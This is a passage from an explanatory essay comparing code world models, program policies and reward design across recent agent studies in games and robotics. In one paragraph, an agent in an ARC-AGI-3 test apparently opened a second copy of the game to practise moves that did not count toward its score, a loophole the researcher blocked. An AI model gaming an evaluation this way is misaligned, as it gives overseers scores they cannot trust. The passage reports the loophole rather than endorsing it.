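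This is not a general limit on language models, since the coding agent in Twin had no written rules and still inferred most of how its games worked from its own moves. Aguilar Martín's August follow-up, *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026), moved from board games to continuous motion and got a mixed result. In one test, a cart could earn a small reward on its left or a large one on its right, but a wall blocked the way to the large one. A planner whose model lacked the wall drove right and stayed stuck against it in every run, while a planner with the true rules went left. In this test and a similar one with a pendulum, GPT-5 models wrote the missing rule in 105 of the 111 cases where their examples included contact with the obstacle.

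When the obstacle was a region of a flat surface, such as a disc, none of the language models' 156 attempts produced the right rule, and most used a straight boundary instead. Yet in many of those cases, a three-line numerical fit could recover the disc from the same data once it was set up to look for a disc. According to Aguilar Martín, the language models had difficulty finding the form and location of the rule. Newer language models may do better, but if their data contain no evidence of a rule, they can only guess it.

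### Testing where the planner goes

The other half of the problem is detecting the error. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* demonstrates two solutions in Beacon, a game invented for the purpose. Each player has a hidden type, 0 or 1, which determines which of two moves is safe on each turn. The other move loses at once, so a safe move reveals the player's type to the opponent. After eight safe moves each, both players guess the other's type. If only one is right, that player wins. Otherwise, the game is a draw.

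The experimenter wrote a model that inferred the opponent's type correctly until the final round and then reversed it. Only one random game in 65,536 reaches that round, so a test of 2,000 random games found no errors in 8,156 checks. The model lost all 1,200 real games, whereas two correct models would have drawn every one.

Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game between planners that used the true rules exposed the error four times. The other solution, searching the game's possible states by following each line of play as deep as it would go, found the error after 17 states.

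The first method needs a trusted copy of the true rules, and it covers only the kind of play its planner produces. The second worked quickly because every unsafe move ends the game, which leaves a single line of play to follow, but in most games the number of lines grows exponentially.

Both methods also have to test the right part of the model. The usual test checks whether the model predicts the next complete state, including information hidden from the players. This test can't detect mistakes in what a player should infer from incomplete information, however many games it uses.

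An agent such as WorldCoder does some of this testing automatically, because it compares its predictions with every real step and its own planner chooses most of those steps. But if the agent opened the door a thousand times, we would still learn almost nothing about whether its model is right about carrying the ball.

### Models that give the planner nothing to rank

In continuous control, many code world models fail more simply, by giving the planner no way to rank actions. *VisualPatchWorld* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) rebuilt six existing methods, including WorldCoder and PoE-World, and ran each with three language models on four simulated tasks. Of the 72 resulting programs, 27 failed in this way. Six did not load, five crashed whenever they ran, and 16 almost always predicted the same next state whatever the action, like a room model whose ball can't move.

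Bai and Xiong tested what a useless model would score by giving the planner a program that always returned the current state. It succeeded in 5% of attempts at moving through a door, 16% at reaching with a two-jointed arm, 69% at moving a cube and none at pushing a T-shaped block. The cube score was high because the planner for that task has a built-in movement towards the goal, which it uses when the model can't rank the alternatives. A model that scores 69% on that task may therefore have contributed nothing to the result.

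These results do not show how well the original methods work, because the rebuilt versions lacked some of their features. The rebuilt WorldCoder, for example, had no optimism constraint, which normally rejects a program in which no action leads to the goal.

Bai and Xiong's own method uses a language model to write six programs that differ in structure, fits their constants numerically and keeps the one that best predicts recordings it has not seen. Even then, a program with a small prediction error could leave out something important. Two of their programs for the arm were almost identical, but only one limited how far the elbow could bend. The elbow rarely reached that limit in the recordings, so adding or removing it hardly changed the prediction error. But without it, the planner chose angles that the arm could not reach. Adding the limit to the program that lacked it raised the success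 rate to 100%, and removing it from the other lowered the rate to 82.8%.

For the T-shaped block, 87% of the recorded contacts were with the bottom bar, but the agent has to push the sides to rotate the block. Programs revised to reduce their average error succeeded in 45.9% of attempts, compared with 80.0% when each face had equal weight. Equal weighting made the rare but important side contacts count for more, so the language model could improve the score by getting them right.

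Some omissions do little harm. A missing wall ruined the plans for the cart but hardly affected those for the door task. None of 48 candidate programs for the door task included the wall between the two rooms, and 43 of them let the agent walk straight through it. Plans made with the programs that the method selected still succeeded in 93% to 95% of attempts, compared with 100% for the true simulator.

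### What the next goal will need

The more we trim a world model for one goal and one planner, the more it resembles the policies it was meant to improve on. `model_A` can still handle some new goals, such as leaving the key in a corner, because it includes the key. For any goal involving the ball, someone has to add the missing rules back to the model.

In code, this may take only a few lines, if someone knows the rules or an agent can discover them. A neural model such as MuZero's has no separate place for the ball, so it would need more training. Keeping the full program and making a trimmed copy for each goal avoids most of this loss. In the room, the planner could then use the trimmed copy to open the door with at most 9,100 calls, and return to the full model when the goal involved the ball. The full model would still have to be accurate about the ball, even when no one was asking the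 robot to move it.

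## Which works better when both are built for the same task?

If an agent will only ever have one goal, it doesn't benefit from a world model's ability to serve other goals. Only its performance and the resources it needs matter. *Code to Control* compared program policies with planners that use code world models in Atari games, Flappy Bird and simulated robots, and the policies almost always performed better. Other studies found that planners performed better in puzzles, board games and a small business simulation, where a move that looks good now can cause trouble later.

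### A controller that only reacts

In *Code to Control*, a language model receives a list of the objects on the screen, with their positions, sizes and velocities, and a list of possible actions. It gets no rules, no stated goal and no demonstration. It writes a Python function that takes the current state and returns an action, and this function plays a game. The language model then uses a record of the game and the score to revise the function. After 20 games, the method keeps the version that scored best.

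In Pong, one version moved the paddle towards the ball's current height, kept arriving late and lost by 8 points. The next version changed the line that sets the paddle's target:

```python
target = ball.y                    # before: lost by 8 points
target = ball.y + 5 * ball.dy      # after: won by 18 points
```

Here `ball.dy` is the distance the ball moves vertically in one time step, so the paddle now heads for where the ball should be five steps later. The revision also made the paddle stop within 4 pixels of its target instead of 8, so the new line may not account for the whole improvement. The language model also had help from its prompt, which included advice to act on where objects are going.

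The new line is a tiny world model inside a policy. It predicts one coordinate of the ball five steps ahead, and is wrong whenever the ball bounces within those steps. These errors do little harm, because the program reads the ball's true position again at the next step. A planner, by contrast, has to predict the ball, the bounces and the opponent's paddle far enough ahead to determine who wins the point.

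The planners did badly at this. In games to 21 points, WorldCoder lost by 19 and PoE-World by 17, although PoE-World also had a human demonstration to learn from. ReAct, in which a language model chooses every move, lost by 17 as well. The controller also needed far less time per action:

| Method | Time to choose one action |
|---|---|
| Code to Control | 11.4 microseconds |
| PPO (neural policy) | 76.5 microseconds |
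| WorldCoder | 46 milliseconds |
| ReAct | 1.29 seconds |

WorldCoder therefore took about 4,000 times as long as the controller. WorldCoder's time is an average, because one round of planning can supply several actions.

The controllers beat WorldCoder and ReAct in all six Atari games. They also beat PPO in all six when PPO had 100,000 steps of practice. After 20 million steps, PPO was ahead in Pong, Breakout and Freeway but still behind in Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby. The Pong controller needed 25,312 steps and seven calls to the language model.

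Each score is the median, over three runs, of the best game in each run, so a lucky game can raise it. Most revisions did not help. Of the 360 games, 72% scored below the best earlier game in the same run, and 28% scored more than a quarter below the previous game. Luck can hardly explain a 35-point gap in Pong, but it could matter where scores were closer.

The planners may also have performed below their best. Piriyakulkij and colleagues, who built PoE-World, reported that it lost at Pong by about 12 points on average, compared with 17 here. All the methods that needed a language model used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small one, and an accurate simulator may be harder for a language model to write than a short controller.

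### The same controller under different physics

In Flappy Bird, the player makes a falling bird flap to pass through gaps between pipes. The best controller survived all 20,000 steps of the test and scored 311. ReAct scored 5 and WorldCoder scored 1. PPO learned to play about as well as the controller, but only after 2 million steps of practice, 93 times as many as the controller needed.

*Code to Control* then tested controllers from three runs under eight changes to the game's physics and layout. All three survived to the end without adjustment when gravity was stronger, when it increased partway through, when the air slowed the bird, and when the gaps were narrower.

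In five other cases, an unchanged controller crashed. A numerical search then adjusted the constants in its code, such as the heights at which it flaps, without calling the language model again. This restored full survival in three cases and improved the other two.

The program did not work when gravity was reversed. It flaps when the bird is below a certain height. Changing that height can't turn the rule into "flap when the bird is too high", so someone would have to rewrite the condition.

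If gravity were reversed, a code world model might need only one sign changed, and a planner could then work out the new timing. That would give world models an advantage under new dynamics, where both approaches have so far seemed to need similar repairs. But this experiment couldn't test that, because WorldCoder failed at the original game.

### Walking, swimming and balancing

Simulated robots in MuJoCo need a number for each motor instead of a choice between a few buttons. Here the language model does not write the whole controller. It looks at 40 recorded steps of random movement and writes 14 terms that might be useful, such as the body's forward speed, the sum of the joint angles in one leg, or a sine wave that could set the rhythm of a gait. The action is then

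action = clip(W · φ(observation, time))

where φ is the list of 14 terms, W is a table of weights, and "clip" keeps each number within the range the motor allows. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot with six motors, W contains 84 numbers. A search method finds them by repeatedly nudging all the weights at random and moving in the directions that raised the score. The method tries six lists of terms for each robot and keeps the best result.

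The table compares these controllers with WorldCoder and GIF-MCTS (the method of Dainese and colleagues), two methods that write a world model and plan with it. The last column shows a planner that uses the true simulator, so its model has no errors.

| Task | Code to Control | WorldCoder | GIF-MCTS | Planner with true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,959 | −69 | −87 | 893 |
| Swimmer | 321 | −19 | −11 | 318 |
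| Hopper | 1,155 | 8 | 57 | 229 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 1,000 | 15 | 5 | 43 |
| Humanoid | 473 | 299 | 154 | 1,861 |
| Reacher | −9.2 | −8.9 | −7.0 | −6.8 |

The controllers beat both world-model methods on nine of the ten tasks, all except Reacher. They beat the planner with the true simulator on six.

Some of these scores are less impressive than they look, because Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid give a reward at every step for staying upright. The Humanoid controller collected 512 points that way and typically finished 0.44 metres behind its starting point. The Hopper controller moved only 1.46 metres in 1,000 steps. HalfCheetah and Swimmer have no such reward, and their controllers travelled 213 and 13 metres.

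The planner with the true simulator was also weak. In Inverted Pendulum, where the robot has to keep a pole balanced on a cart, it scored 42.5 even though its model was perfect, while the controller scored 1,000. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) gave an exact code model to a better planner, which samples many action sequences, keeps the best and samples again near them. It succeeded in every episode of a task where the robot first has to swing the pole upright.

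The controllers also had an advantage in that the search tuned their weights on scores from the real simulator, which the language models that wrote the world models could not run. The paper did not match how much experience each method received. The MuJoCo results therefore show that these controllers beat these planners, but not that policies generally beat world models at continuous control.

### When looking ahead pays

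Schwoebel and colleagues also compared a planner with a reactive rule in a simulated software project. Shipping features adds technical debt (shortcuts in the code that must be fixed later), and every four units of debt create another bug. The score after 12 steps is the number of features shipped, minus bugs, minus half the debt. Shipping as much as possible therefore looks good at first but loses points later.

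| How the agent chose its actions | Score | Planning time for the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Looked three steps ahead with a code world model | 7.5 | 0.03 seconds |
| Followed a reactive rule | 5.0 | None |
| Chose at random | 3.8 | None |
| Looked two steps ahead with a language model's predictions | 0.0 | 86 seconds |

Planning with the code model scored 7.5, the same as planning with the true rules. Planning with the language model's predictions did worse than choosing actions at random, partly because the planner treated an action as having no effect whenever the model's reply was not formatted as a readable state. In a related test, planners using simple statistical models and neural networks trained on 10,000 recorded steps scored between −7.4 and 5.7, so planning with a poor model can be worse than using no model.

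This comparison covers one small world, and the language model that wrote the code had the rules in plain words. The reactive rule was also a fixed heuristic, whereas *Code to Control* improved its policies over 20 rounds. The world is deterministic, so a program that listed the planner's 12 actions for a given starting state would also score 7.5. The planner's advantage was that it found those actions without anyone having to work out a rule.

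This advantage is larger in puzzles. Code to Control follows earlier work by the same four researchers on TheoryCoder, an agent that plans with a code world model. GPT-4o writes a Python program that predicts the result of each move. People supply a set of abstract actions in PDDL, such as "push a box into a hole without getting another box stuck". A fast planner arranges these actions into a rough plan, and breadth-first search in the Python model then finds the moves for each step.

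The abstract of the TheoryCoder paper, *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025), reports that methods "directly synthesizing a policy perform poorly". These policies were lists of moves, not programs. GPT-o1, a reasoning model from 2024, was asked to list the moves for each level. It had up to six attempts and saw what had happened in the earlier ones.

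| Game | Levels | GPT-o1 solved | TheoryCoder solved | TheoryCoder's calls to its language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Push Boulders | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| BabyAI | 17 | 12 | 17 | 2 |
| Baba Is You | 13 | 8 | 13 | 7 |

(In Baba Is You, players push words around to change the rules of the level.)

When Ahmed and colleagues gave GPT-o1 the true transition rules for Baba Is You and a high-level plan that would win each level, it solved 9 levels instead of 8, so ignorance of the rules was not its main problem. It still had to find the individual moves, a step that TheoryCoder leaves to a search algorithm.

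Even so, the search was slow, taking 435 seconds to plan one level of Push Boulders. Without the abstract actions, the planner could not finish that level or one level of Sokoban within the 500-second limit. TheoryCoder's success therefore depended partly on people who knew how to break the puzzles into stages. We also don't know how well a general Sokoban program, revised over many games, would have done.

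Lehrach and colleagues found that planning also works better in board games against an opponent. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* reproduced their result for tic-tac-toe and Connect Four.

### Does a coding agent need a world model in code?

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small grid games that hide both the rules and the goal, so an agent must first work these out. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) had a coding agent write a Python model of each game, check it against every recorded move, simplify it and plan with it. On the 25 public games, the agent scored 41.3% with GPT-5.4 and 58.1% with GPT-5.5. An agent scores higher by completing levels in fewer actions, measured against people playing for the first time.

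In an earlier version of the test, one agent appears to have found an easier way to get a world model by opening a second copy of the game, where it could try out moves that didn't count towards its score. Rodionov blocked this loophole and did not use the affected results.

The first study could not show which parts of the method mattered. Its follow-up, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), compared four versions of a simpler agent:

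- The text version keeps a description of the game in words. It can still write and run short scripts.
- The code version must also maintain an executable world model and planning code.
- The simplified version also receives regular prompts to replace special cases in its model with general rules.
- The checked version also receives templates, and programs that replay recorded moves in the model and report any mismatch.

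Each version played every game once with each language model at two levels of reasoning effort. The table shows the average scores.

| Language model and effort | Text | Code | Simplified | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

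Requiring an executable model, without the simplification or checking, helped in only one of the four settings. With GPT-5.5, the text version did better at both effort levels, by 7.7 and 2.8 points. Rodionov suggests that writing a simulator took effort away from solving the game. The checked version always came first, but it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many price-weighted tokens as the text version. It added the templates along with the checking programs, so the checks alone may not explain its lead.

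Using a stronger language model and more reasoning affected the score more than the choice of version did. Averaged over the four versions, the score rose from 34 in the weakest setting to 73 in the strongest. Within a single setting, the best and worst versions were 5 to 14 points apart. Some of the smaller differences may be chance, because the score on a single game can vary widely between runs. In the strongest setting, the checked version scored 4.8 on a game where it had scored between 48 and 100 in the other three settings.

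Rodionov then ran updated versions of both the text agent and the checked agent with GPT-5.6 Sol. At extra-high effort, the checked version completed all 183 levels and the text version missed five. At maximum effort, both completed every level. The text version used 41% fewer actions than people, and the checked version used 55% fewer but needed more than three times as many tokens as the text version. GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games, so its training data may have included material about them. ARC-AGI-3 is now close to solved. In November 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The model scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

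Twin showed a larger benefit from a world model in code. It completed 179 levels, while the same coding agent without the model and planner completed 148. One possible reason is that Twin does not let its agent move until the program reproduces every past move, whereas Rodionov's agents were told to check their models but could skip the check.

In all of Rodionov's versions, the coding agent chose the moves itself instead of writing a policy as a program, so the comparison is between a world model in code and one in words. A capable language model with a written description of a game can apparently do much of a planner's work, especially if it can run a short script when it needs an exact answer.

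### What kind of task favours which?

In Pong, Flappy Bird and pole balancing, the right action is usually apparent from the current state and a short extrapolation, and the agent can correct a small mistake at the next step. A short rule is therefore enough, and the score quickly shows whether a revision has improved it. A planner has to simulate many steps to reach a similar decision, and errors in its model add up over those steps.

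Sokoban and the software project are different because a move can cause problems that appear much later. We would expect planners to do better on such tasks, given the theorems on representation complexity. *Code to Control* likewise limits its argument to reactive tasks and suggests that planning may be better where an agent has to look far ahead.

*AutoHarness* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write complete policies for 16 one-player text games, revising each up to 256 times. Compared with GPT-5.2, which reasoned at length before every move, the programs did better in three games, worse in five and equally well in eight. The programs cost almost nothing to run, while testing GPT-5.2 cost about $640. The experiment left out two-player games because they often require an agent to search through an opponent's possible replies during play, and a program would need a world model to do this.

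Besides the type of task, uneven comparisons could also explain these results. In Code to Control, the policies got 20 rounds of revision or a numerical search, and the planners they faced were weak. In the software project, the world model got a well-matched planner, and its rival was a fixed rule. In TheoryCoder's puzzles, the world model got hand-written abstractions, and its rival was a language model writing out moves. In each case, the winner was the approach the researchers set out to develop. Rodionov's ablation is an exception, because he designed the world-model agent but found that a text description did nearly as well.

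None of these comparisons tested a program policy and a world model on the same series of new goals. The Flappy Bird tests changed the physics and the layout but kept the aim of the game. In a slightly closer test, TheoryCoder used its world model from one version of Baba Is You to solve all 40 levels of another, where the winning object could be a key, a ball or a flag. But no program policy attempted those levels, and a policy could also have read the goal from the words on the board, which show which object wins.

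TheoryCoder's successor, TheoryCoder-2, gives some idea of how many tokens reuse can save. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* compared TheoryCoder-2, which writes its own abstract actions, with a language model that wrote out the moves for each level. Both methods solved all of the first five games, but TheoryCoder-2 used about 90,000 tokens and the other method 19,000. The next three levels combined earlier skills and had different winning conditions. TheoryCoder-2 reused what it had built and needed 7,000 tokens for all three, while the other method needed 121,000. TheoryCoder-2 solved two of the three, which no other method did. However, the method that wrote out moves had to start from nothing on every level, while a program policy might have kept some of its code.

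## Can a finished program policy be made to serve new goals?

Gallego (2026), in *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax*, gave a finished program policy 48 new goals. The unchanged policy never reads the goal, so it succeeded only by accident, in about a third of its attempts. Coding agents then separated the policy's knowledge of the game from its strategy and wrote a program that produces a new strategy for each goal. With these strategies, the success rate was 71%.

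### When success at a subgoal misleads

Craftax, the survival game in which Matthews and colleagues trained their neural agents, has nine floors, numbered 0 to 8 and joined by ladders. The game generates a new world for each episode. The agent sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it, so its program has to build maps and estimate what the agent can't see.

Coding agents wrote the original policy in C, with the goal of reaching the last floor within 100,000 actions. At first they saw only the outcomes of whole episodes, and progress stalled at a policy that reached the last floor in 0.29% of 2,048 test worlds. Gallego then gave them results for each floor, and later let them restart from saved points deep in the game. The final version reached the last floor in 50.49% of the same worlds.

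To reach a distant floor, the agent has to achieve many smaller things first. It is tempting to work on each of these separately and keep any change that raises its success rate, but this can make the whole policy worse. Suppose the agent is on floor 7 and has to go back to floor 6 for food. One version of the trip succeeds 90% of the time, but leaves the agent so weak that it then reaches the last floor only 20% of the time. Another version succeeds 80% of the time, but the agent comes back well supplied and then reaches the last floor 50% of the time. The second version is more than twice as good:

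0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, but 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40

Gallego found the same thing in practice when comparing 15 revised parts of the policy from one round of development. The more a revision helped the agent reach the next floor, the less it tended to help it reach the last one (rank correlation −0.71). One change lowered the chance of reaching floor 3 by 1.85 percentage points but raised the chance of reaching floor 8 by 4.33. In another case, a supply planner halved the time the agent spent without water but led it past guarded water, which reduced arrivals at the last floor by 2.34 points.

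The coding agents therefore started the old and new programs from the same saved state and compared how often each went on to reach the last floor. Selecting changes this way fits a policy closely to its goal. A long detour for armour may help an agent that has to survive until floor 8, but could waste time for one that only needs six pieces of coal.

### Splitting the policy in two

Gallego had coding agents split the policy into a fixed machine and a rule program. The machine contains what might be useful for many goals, such as maps, models of the world and its resources, and skills for navigation and crafting. The rule program contains the strategy. At each step, the policy checks the rules in order of priority, with survival and combat at the top, and the first rule that applies determines the action.

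In the room, a similar split would look like this:

```python
def rules_A(s):                       # open the door
    if s.holding != "key":     return fetch(s, "key")
    if s.robot != DOORSTEP:    return go_to(s, DOORSTEP)
    return "toggle"

def rules_B(s):                       # ball in a corner
    if s.ball in CORNERS:      return "drop"
    if s.holding != "ball":    return fetch(s, "ball")
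    if s.robot not in CORNERS: return go_to(s, nearest_corner(s.robot))
    return "drop"
```

Here `fetch`, `go_to` and `nearest_corner` belong to the machine. `fetch` returns the next action needed to put down anything else the robot is holding, walk to an object and pick it up. The two strategies are short because the machine handles most of the steps. If we had split up the program for goal A without thinking about other goals, we might have written `fetch_key`, which couldn't fetch the ball.

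The agents split a later version of the policy, which they had improved at beating the final boss and translated into C++. Moving code around can easily change what it does, so Gallego required the split policy to behave exactly like the unsplit one. In 320 worlds, the two chose the same action at all 15.6 million decisions, though they could still differ in situations that never came up in those worlds. The split took the coding agents less than two hours.

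The resulting rule program has 149 ordered rules and 152 helper functions. To see how much of the strategy had moved into the rules, Gallego counted the places where the code refers to a particular floor by number. The rule program contained 95% of these references, and the rest, in the machine's decision-making code, were facts about the game, such as which floors are lit. Running the rules through an interpreter doubled the time per decision to 19.7 microseconds, but compiling the rules and the machine together brought it back to 9.5.

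### Compiling a goal into rules

After the split, a new goal needs only a new rule program. A language model could write one each time, perhaps one that calls stored skills, as Voyager's programs do. Gallego instead had a language model write a goal compiler in Python. The compiler can produce rules for any goal expressed in a small goal language, without further calls to the language model.

A goal in this language is a list of up to eight stages. Each stage requires the agent either to reach a certain floor or to hold certain amounts of materials such as wood, stone, coal and iron. A materials stage can also set a reserve that the agent must keep until the end of the task. The agent must complete the stages in order without dying.

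In one of the test tasks, the agent had to reach floor 1, return to floor 0, hold six pieces of coal, and reach floor 2, keeping at least two pieces of coal after the third stage. A fixed translator first turns this description into tables of numbers:

| Stage | Target floor | Coal to hold | Coal to keep from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach floor 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Return to floor 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
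| Hold six coal, keep two | −1 (no target floor) | 6 | 2 |
| Reach floor 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The next part of the compiler is the emitter, which is the part the language model wrote. It reads the tables and writes one new rule, along with any helper functions the rule needs. Because this task goes deeper than floor 1, the emitter keeps more of the old policy's equipment preparation than it would for an easier task. The task also involves going back up, so the emitter includes this line:

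```c
if (target<a.level) return travel(0);
```

If the target floor is above the current one, this line calls the machine's existing navigation skill to take the agent up.

Finally, a linker inserts the new rule into the old rule program, below the survival rules, and disables the old rules for descending to floor 8. The new rule then sends the agent through the four stages, but the survival rules can interrupt it at any time. Once the agent has held six pieces of coal, a filter blocks any action that would leave it with fewer than two.

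The block-stacking policies with goal predicates and registers read the goal while they run, whereas Gallego's compiler reads each goal beforehand and produces a separate program that a person can inspect.

### Forty-eight new tasks

Five searches each produced one compiler. In each search, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote three emitters and received their results on 16 training tasks with two to four stages. The emitter that did best on eight other tasks became part of that search's compiler. The 48 test tasks were new to all five compilers, and two thirds were longer than any training task. Gallego ran each task in 32 worlds, with a limit of 50,000 actions.

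The unchanged policy succeeded in 32.4% of attempts. It visits floors and gathers materials on its way down, which happens to complete some tasks. But it broke the reserve requirement 164 times in 1,536 attempts. Adding the filter that protects reserves raised its success rate to 36.2%. Gallego also tried a prescribed controller, which either goes to the required floor or gets the necessary tools and gathers the required materials. It succeeded in 36.9% of attempts, hardly more than the unchanged policy with the filter.

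The compiled policies succeeded in 71.3% of attempts. The five compilers' averages ranged only from 70.7% to 72.1%, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky search.

| Stages in the task | Old policy with reserve filter | Compiled policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 57.0% | 74.9% |
| 5 or 6 | 34.2% | 71.8% |
| 7 or 8 | 17.4% | 67.2% |
| All tasks | 36.2% | 71.3% |

The compiled policies did only slightly worse on long tasks. If every stage had the same independent risk of failure, a 75% success rate on three-stage tasks would imply about 51% on seven-stage tasks. The actual drop was smaller, probably in part because the tasks involve only floors 0 to 3, so later stages often send the agent back to places it already knows.

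Tasks that combined two materials had the lowest success rate, 61.1%, compared with 80.0% for tasks that involved only moving between floors. Gallego noticed during development that the reserves often interfered with crafting. For example, an agent that has to keep its iron can't use it to make a pickaxe. The compiled rules allow for this by adjusting the agent's stocks and route.

For 12 of the test tasks, Gallego compared the general compilers with a separate search for each task, in which a language model wrote three emitters for that task alone and he kept the best. The chosen emitters succeeded in 65.6% of attempts and the general compilers in 69.5%. Gallego describes them as on par, although he had not set a margin in advance for what would count as equal. Each single-task search was also short, and a longer one might have overtaken the general compiler, whose development included more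 practice on problems that many tasks share.

The general compiler costs more to develop but nothing to adapt to another task. The table counts the practice episodes each search used:

| Purpose | One general compiler | One task |
|---|---|---|
| Trying three emitters | 3 × 16 tasks × 4 worlds = 192 | 3 × 8 worlds = 24 |
| Choosing the best | 3 × 8 tasks × 8 worlds = 192 | 3 × 8 worlds = 24 |
| Running older policies for comparison | 256 | 32 |
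| Total | 640 | 80 |

A search for the general compiler uses 640 episodes and a separate search for one task uses 80, so the compiler uses fewer episodes in total once there are more than eight tasks. Separate searches for all 48 test tasks would have used 3,840 episodes. The language model wrote about 13,400 tokens in a compiler search and about 7,500 in a search for one task, so the compiler uses fewer tokens in total from the second task on.

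This calculation leaves out the cost of the machine because both methods use it. Developing the original policy took 11.8 million output tokens, nearly as many as 1,600 searches for a single task would use. Anyone who already has such a policy can treat that as money already spent. For someone who wants only these 48 goals, writing simpler programs from scratch might cost less, but Gallego did not test that.

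### What did the machine contribute?

The prescribed controller used the same machine as the compiled policies but succeeded only about half as often, so reusable knowledge alone was not enough. The language model also had to use trial runs to identify which strategies worked for this kind of goal, and write them into the emitter. A planner with a good world model could in principle infer for itself that it needs extra iron before it can make a pickaxe.

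We can't tell how much the machine added, because every method in the test used it. An earlier experiment suggests that the machine is hard to do without. Coding agents that started with no policy used 737,000 tokens trying to reach the last floor and failed, but that goal is much harder than the test tasks.

The machine also contains models of the world. The policy's safety filter is a small planner that simulates 24 continuations of eight steps each and blocks actions it predicts will be fatal. Its goal, staying alive, is part of every task in the test. The result is therefore better evidence for keeping knowledge separate from goals than for choosing policies over world models. WorldCoder also separates knowledge from goals, but its planner works out a strategy when it receives a goal, whereas Gallego's compiler contains strategies that a language model found earlier.

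The new goals were also close to the old one. On its way to floor 8, the original policy already had to pass through these floors, gather materials and sometimes go back up for supplies. In the room, this would be like changing the goal from opening the door to leaving the key in a corner. The goal language can't express "defeat three trolls" or "never enter floor 2", so a person would have to extend it first. A goal that needed a new skill would also require changes to the machine.

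All of this took place in one game. The coding agents could read its source code during development, although the finished policies saw only what a player would see. An agent in an unfamiliar world would first have to discover the rules.

None of the baselines was a planner with a separate world model. Searching through single actions would be hopeless in tasks that can take thousands of them, but a planner could compare whole programs. *One Life to Learn* (2025) tried something similar in a survival game. It used a learned world model to simulate two plans in each of three scenarios, such as one in which an agent with low health has to defeat two zombies. Both the plans and the reward functions that scored them were code. The better plan scored higher in all three scenarios, which would happen by chance one time in eight. An agent could perhaps use a model like this to choose between several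 compiled programs before running one.

### Retraining a network for each goal

A language model can also respond to a new goal by writing a reward function and leaving a learning algorithm to train a new neural policy. A planner can work with `reward_B`, but a network that starts out moving at random would rarely earn that reward, so it learns faster if it also gets credit for partial progress:

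```python
def shaped_reward_B(s):
    if s.ball in CORNERS:
        return 1.0
    if s.holding == "ball":
        return 0.5 - 0.05 * distance(s.robot, nearest_corner(s.robot))
    return -0.05 * distance(s.robot, s.ball)
```

The reward values have to be right. If the first reward were 0.4 instead of 1.0, the robot would earn more by never dropping the ball.

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) automated this kind of design for simulated robots. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward function, and writes 16 reward functions. A learning algorithm trains a policy with each one that runs. GPT-4 then receives the reward function that produced the best policy, with a summary of how the value of each term changed during training, and writes 16 new versions. Each search has five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches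 per task, for up to 400 training runs per task.

The resulting reward functions led to better policies than reward functions written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. Ma and colleagues also trained a simulated robot hand to spin a pen, a skill that would be very hard to write as a list of rules. The hand first learned to turn the pen to random orientations, then trained on the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin. A policy trained only on spinning never completed a full cycle. Training for one goal can therefore help a policy learn a related one, but the new goal still needed more training.

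The reward function is readable code, but the robot is still controlled by network weights, as the survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026) points out. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) instead has a coding agent rewrite the robot's controller after each trial. This takes much less computation than training a network each time, but it performs worse on tasks that benefit from a lot of training.

A trained policy can also earn a high score in a way nobody wanted. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, asked for a humanoid robot that gently pushes a package to its destination. The robot trained with Eureka's reward function threw the package. In their own method, an AI model that can interpret images watches the trained robot and describes what went wrong, so that the next reward function can correct it. On four humanoid tasks, this method raised a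 rating of how well the robots followed instructions from 0.47 to 0.70, but had slightly fewer successes than Eureka. Another AI model gave these ratings, so they may contain errors.

Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, compared several such methods under the same conditions. Most of the searches trained 40 policy networks for a million steps each. One of Gallego's searches for a single task used about a million steps in total, but it started with working skills, while the networks had to learn to move from scratch. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also found that on seven of ten robot-arm tasks, writing 16 reward functions at once worked about as well as producing the same number over several rounds of revision. Revision helped on the other three.

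If most of the knowledge needed to write a good reward function is the same from task to task, a system could learn it once. Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Causal Reward World Models*, using data from 14 tasks for simulated robot hands. Despite the name, their system gives a language model a map of which reward terms really affect success, rather than giving a planner predictions of the next state. The map helps the language model avoid misleading terms. For example, a reward for opening a pair of scissors had led the robot to hold them slightly open and collect the reward forever. On six new tasks, the language model's reward functions worked about as well as those from methods with several rounds of revision, each of which took about an hour on eight powerful processors. As with Gallego's compiler, work done in advance reduced the work needed for each new goal, but every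 new goal still required training a policy.

But a network doesn't always need retraining for a new goal. *BFM-Zero* (2025) used forward-backward representations to train a single policy for a humanoid robot. The policy can take a new reward function or target pose as input and act on it without further training. If training didn't cover a goal well, a short search through the policy's learned space of behaviours can improve the result without changing its weights.
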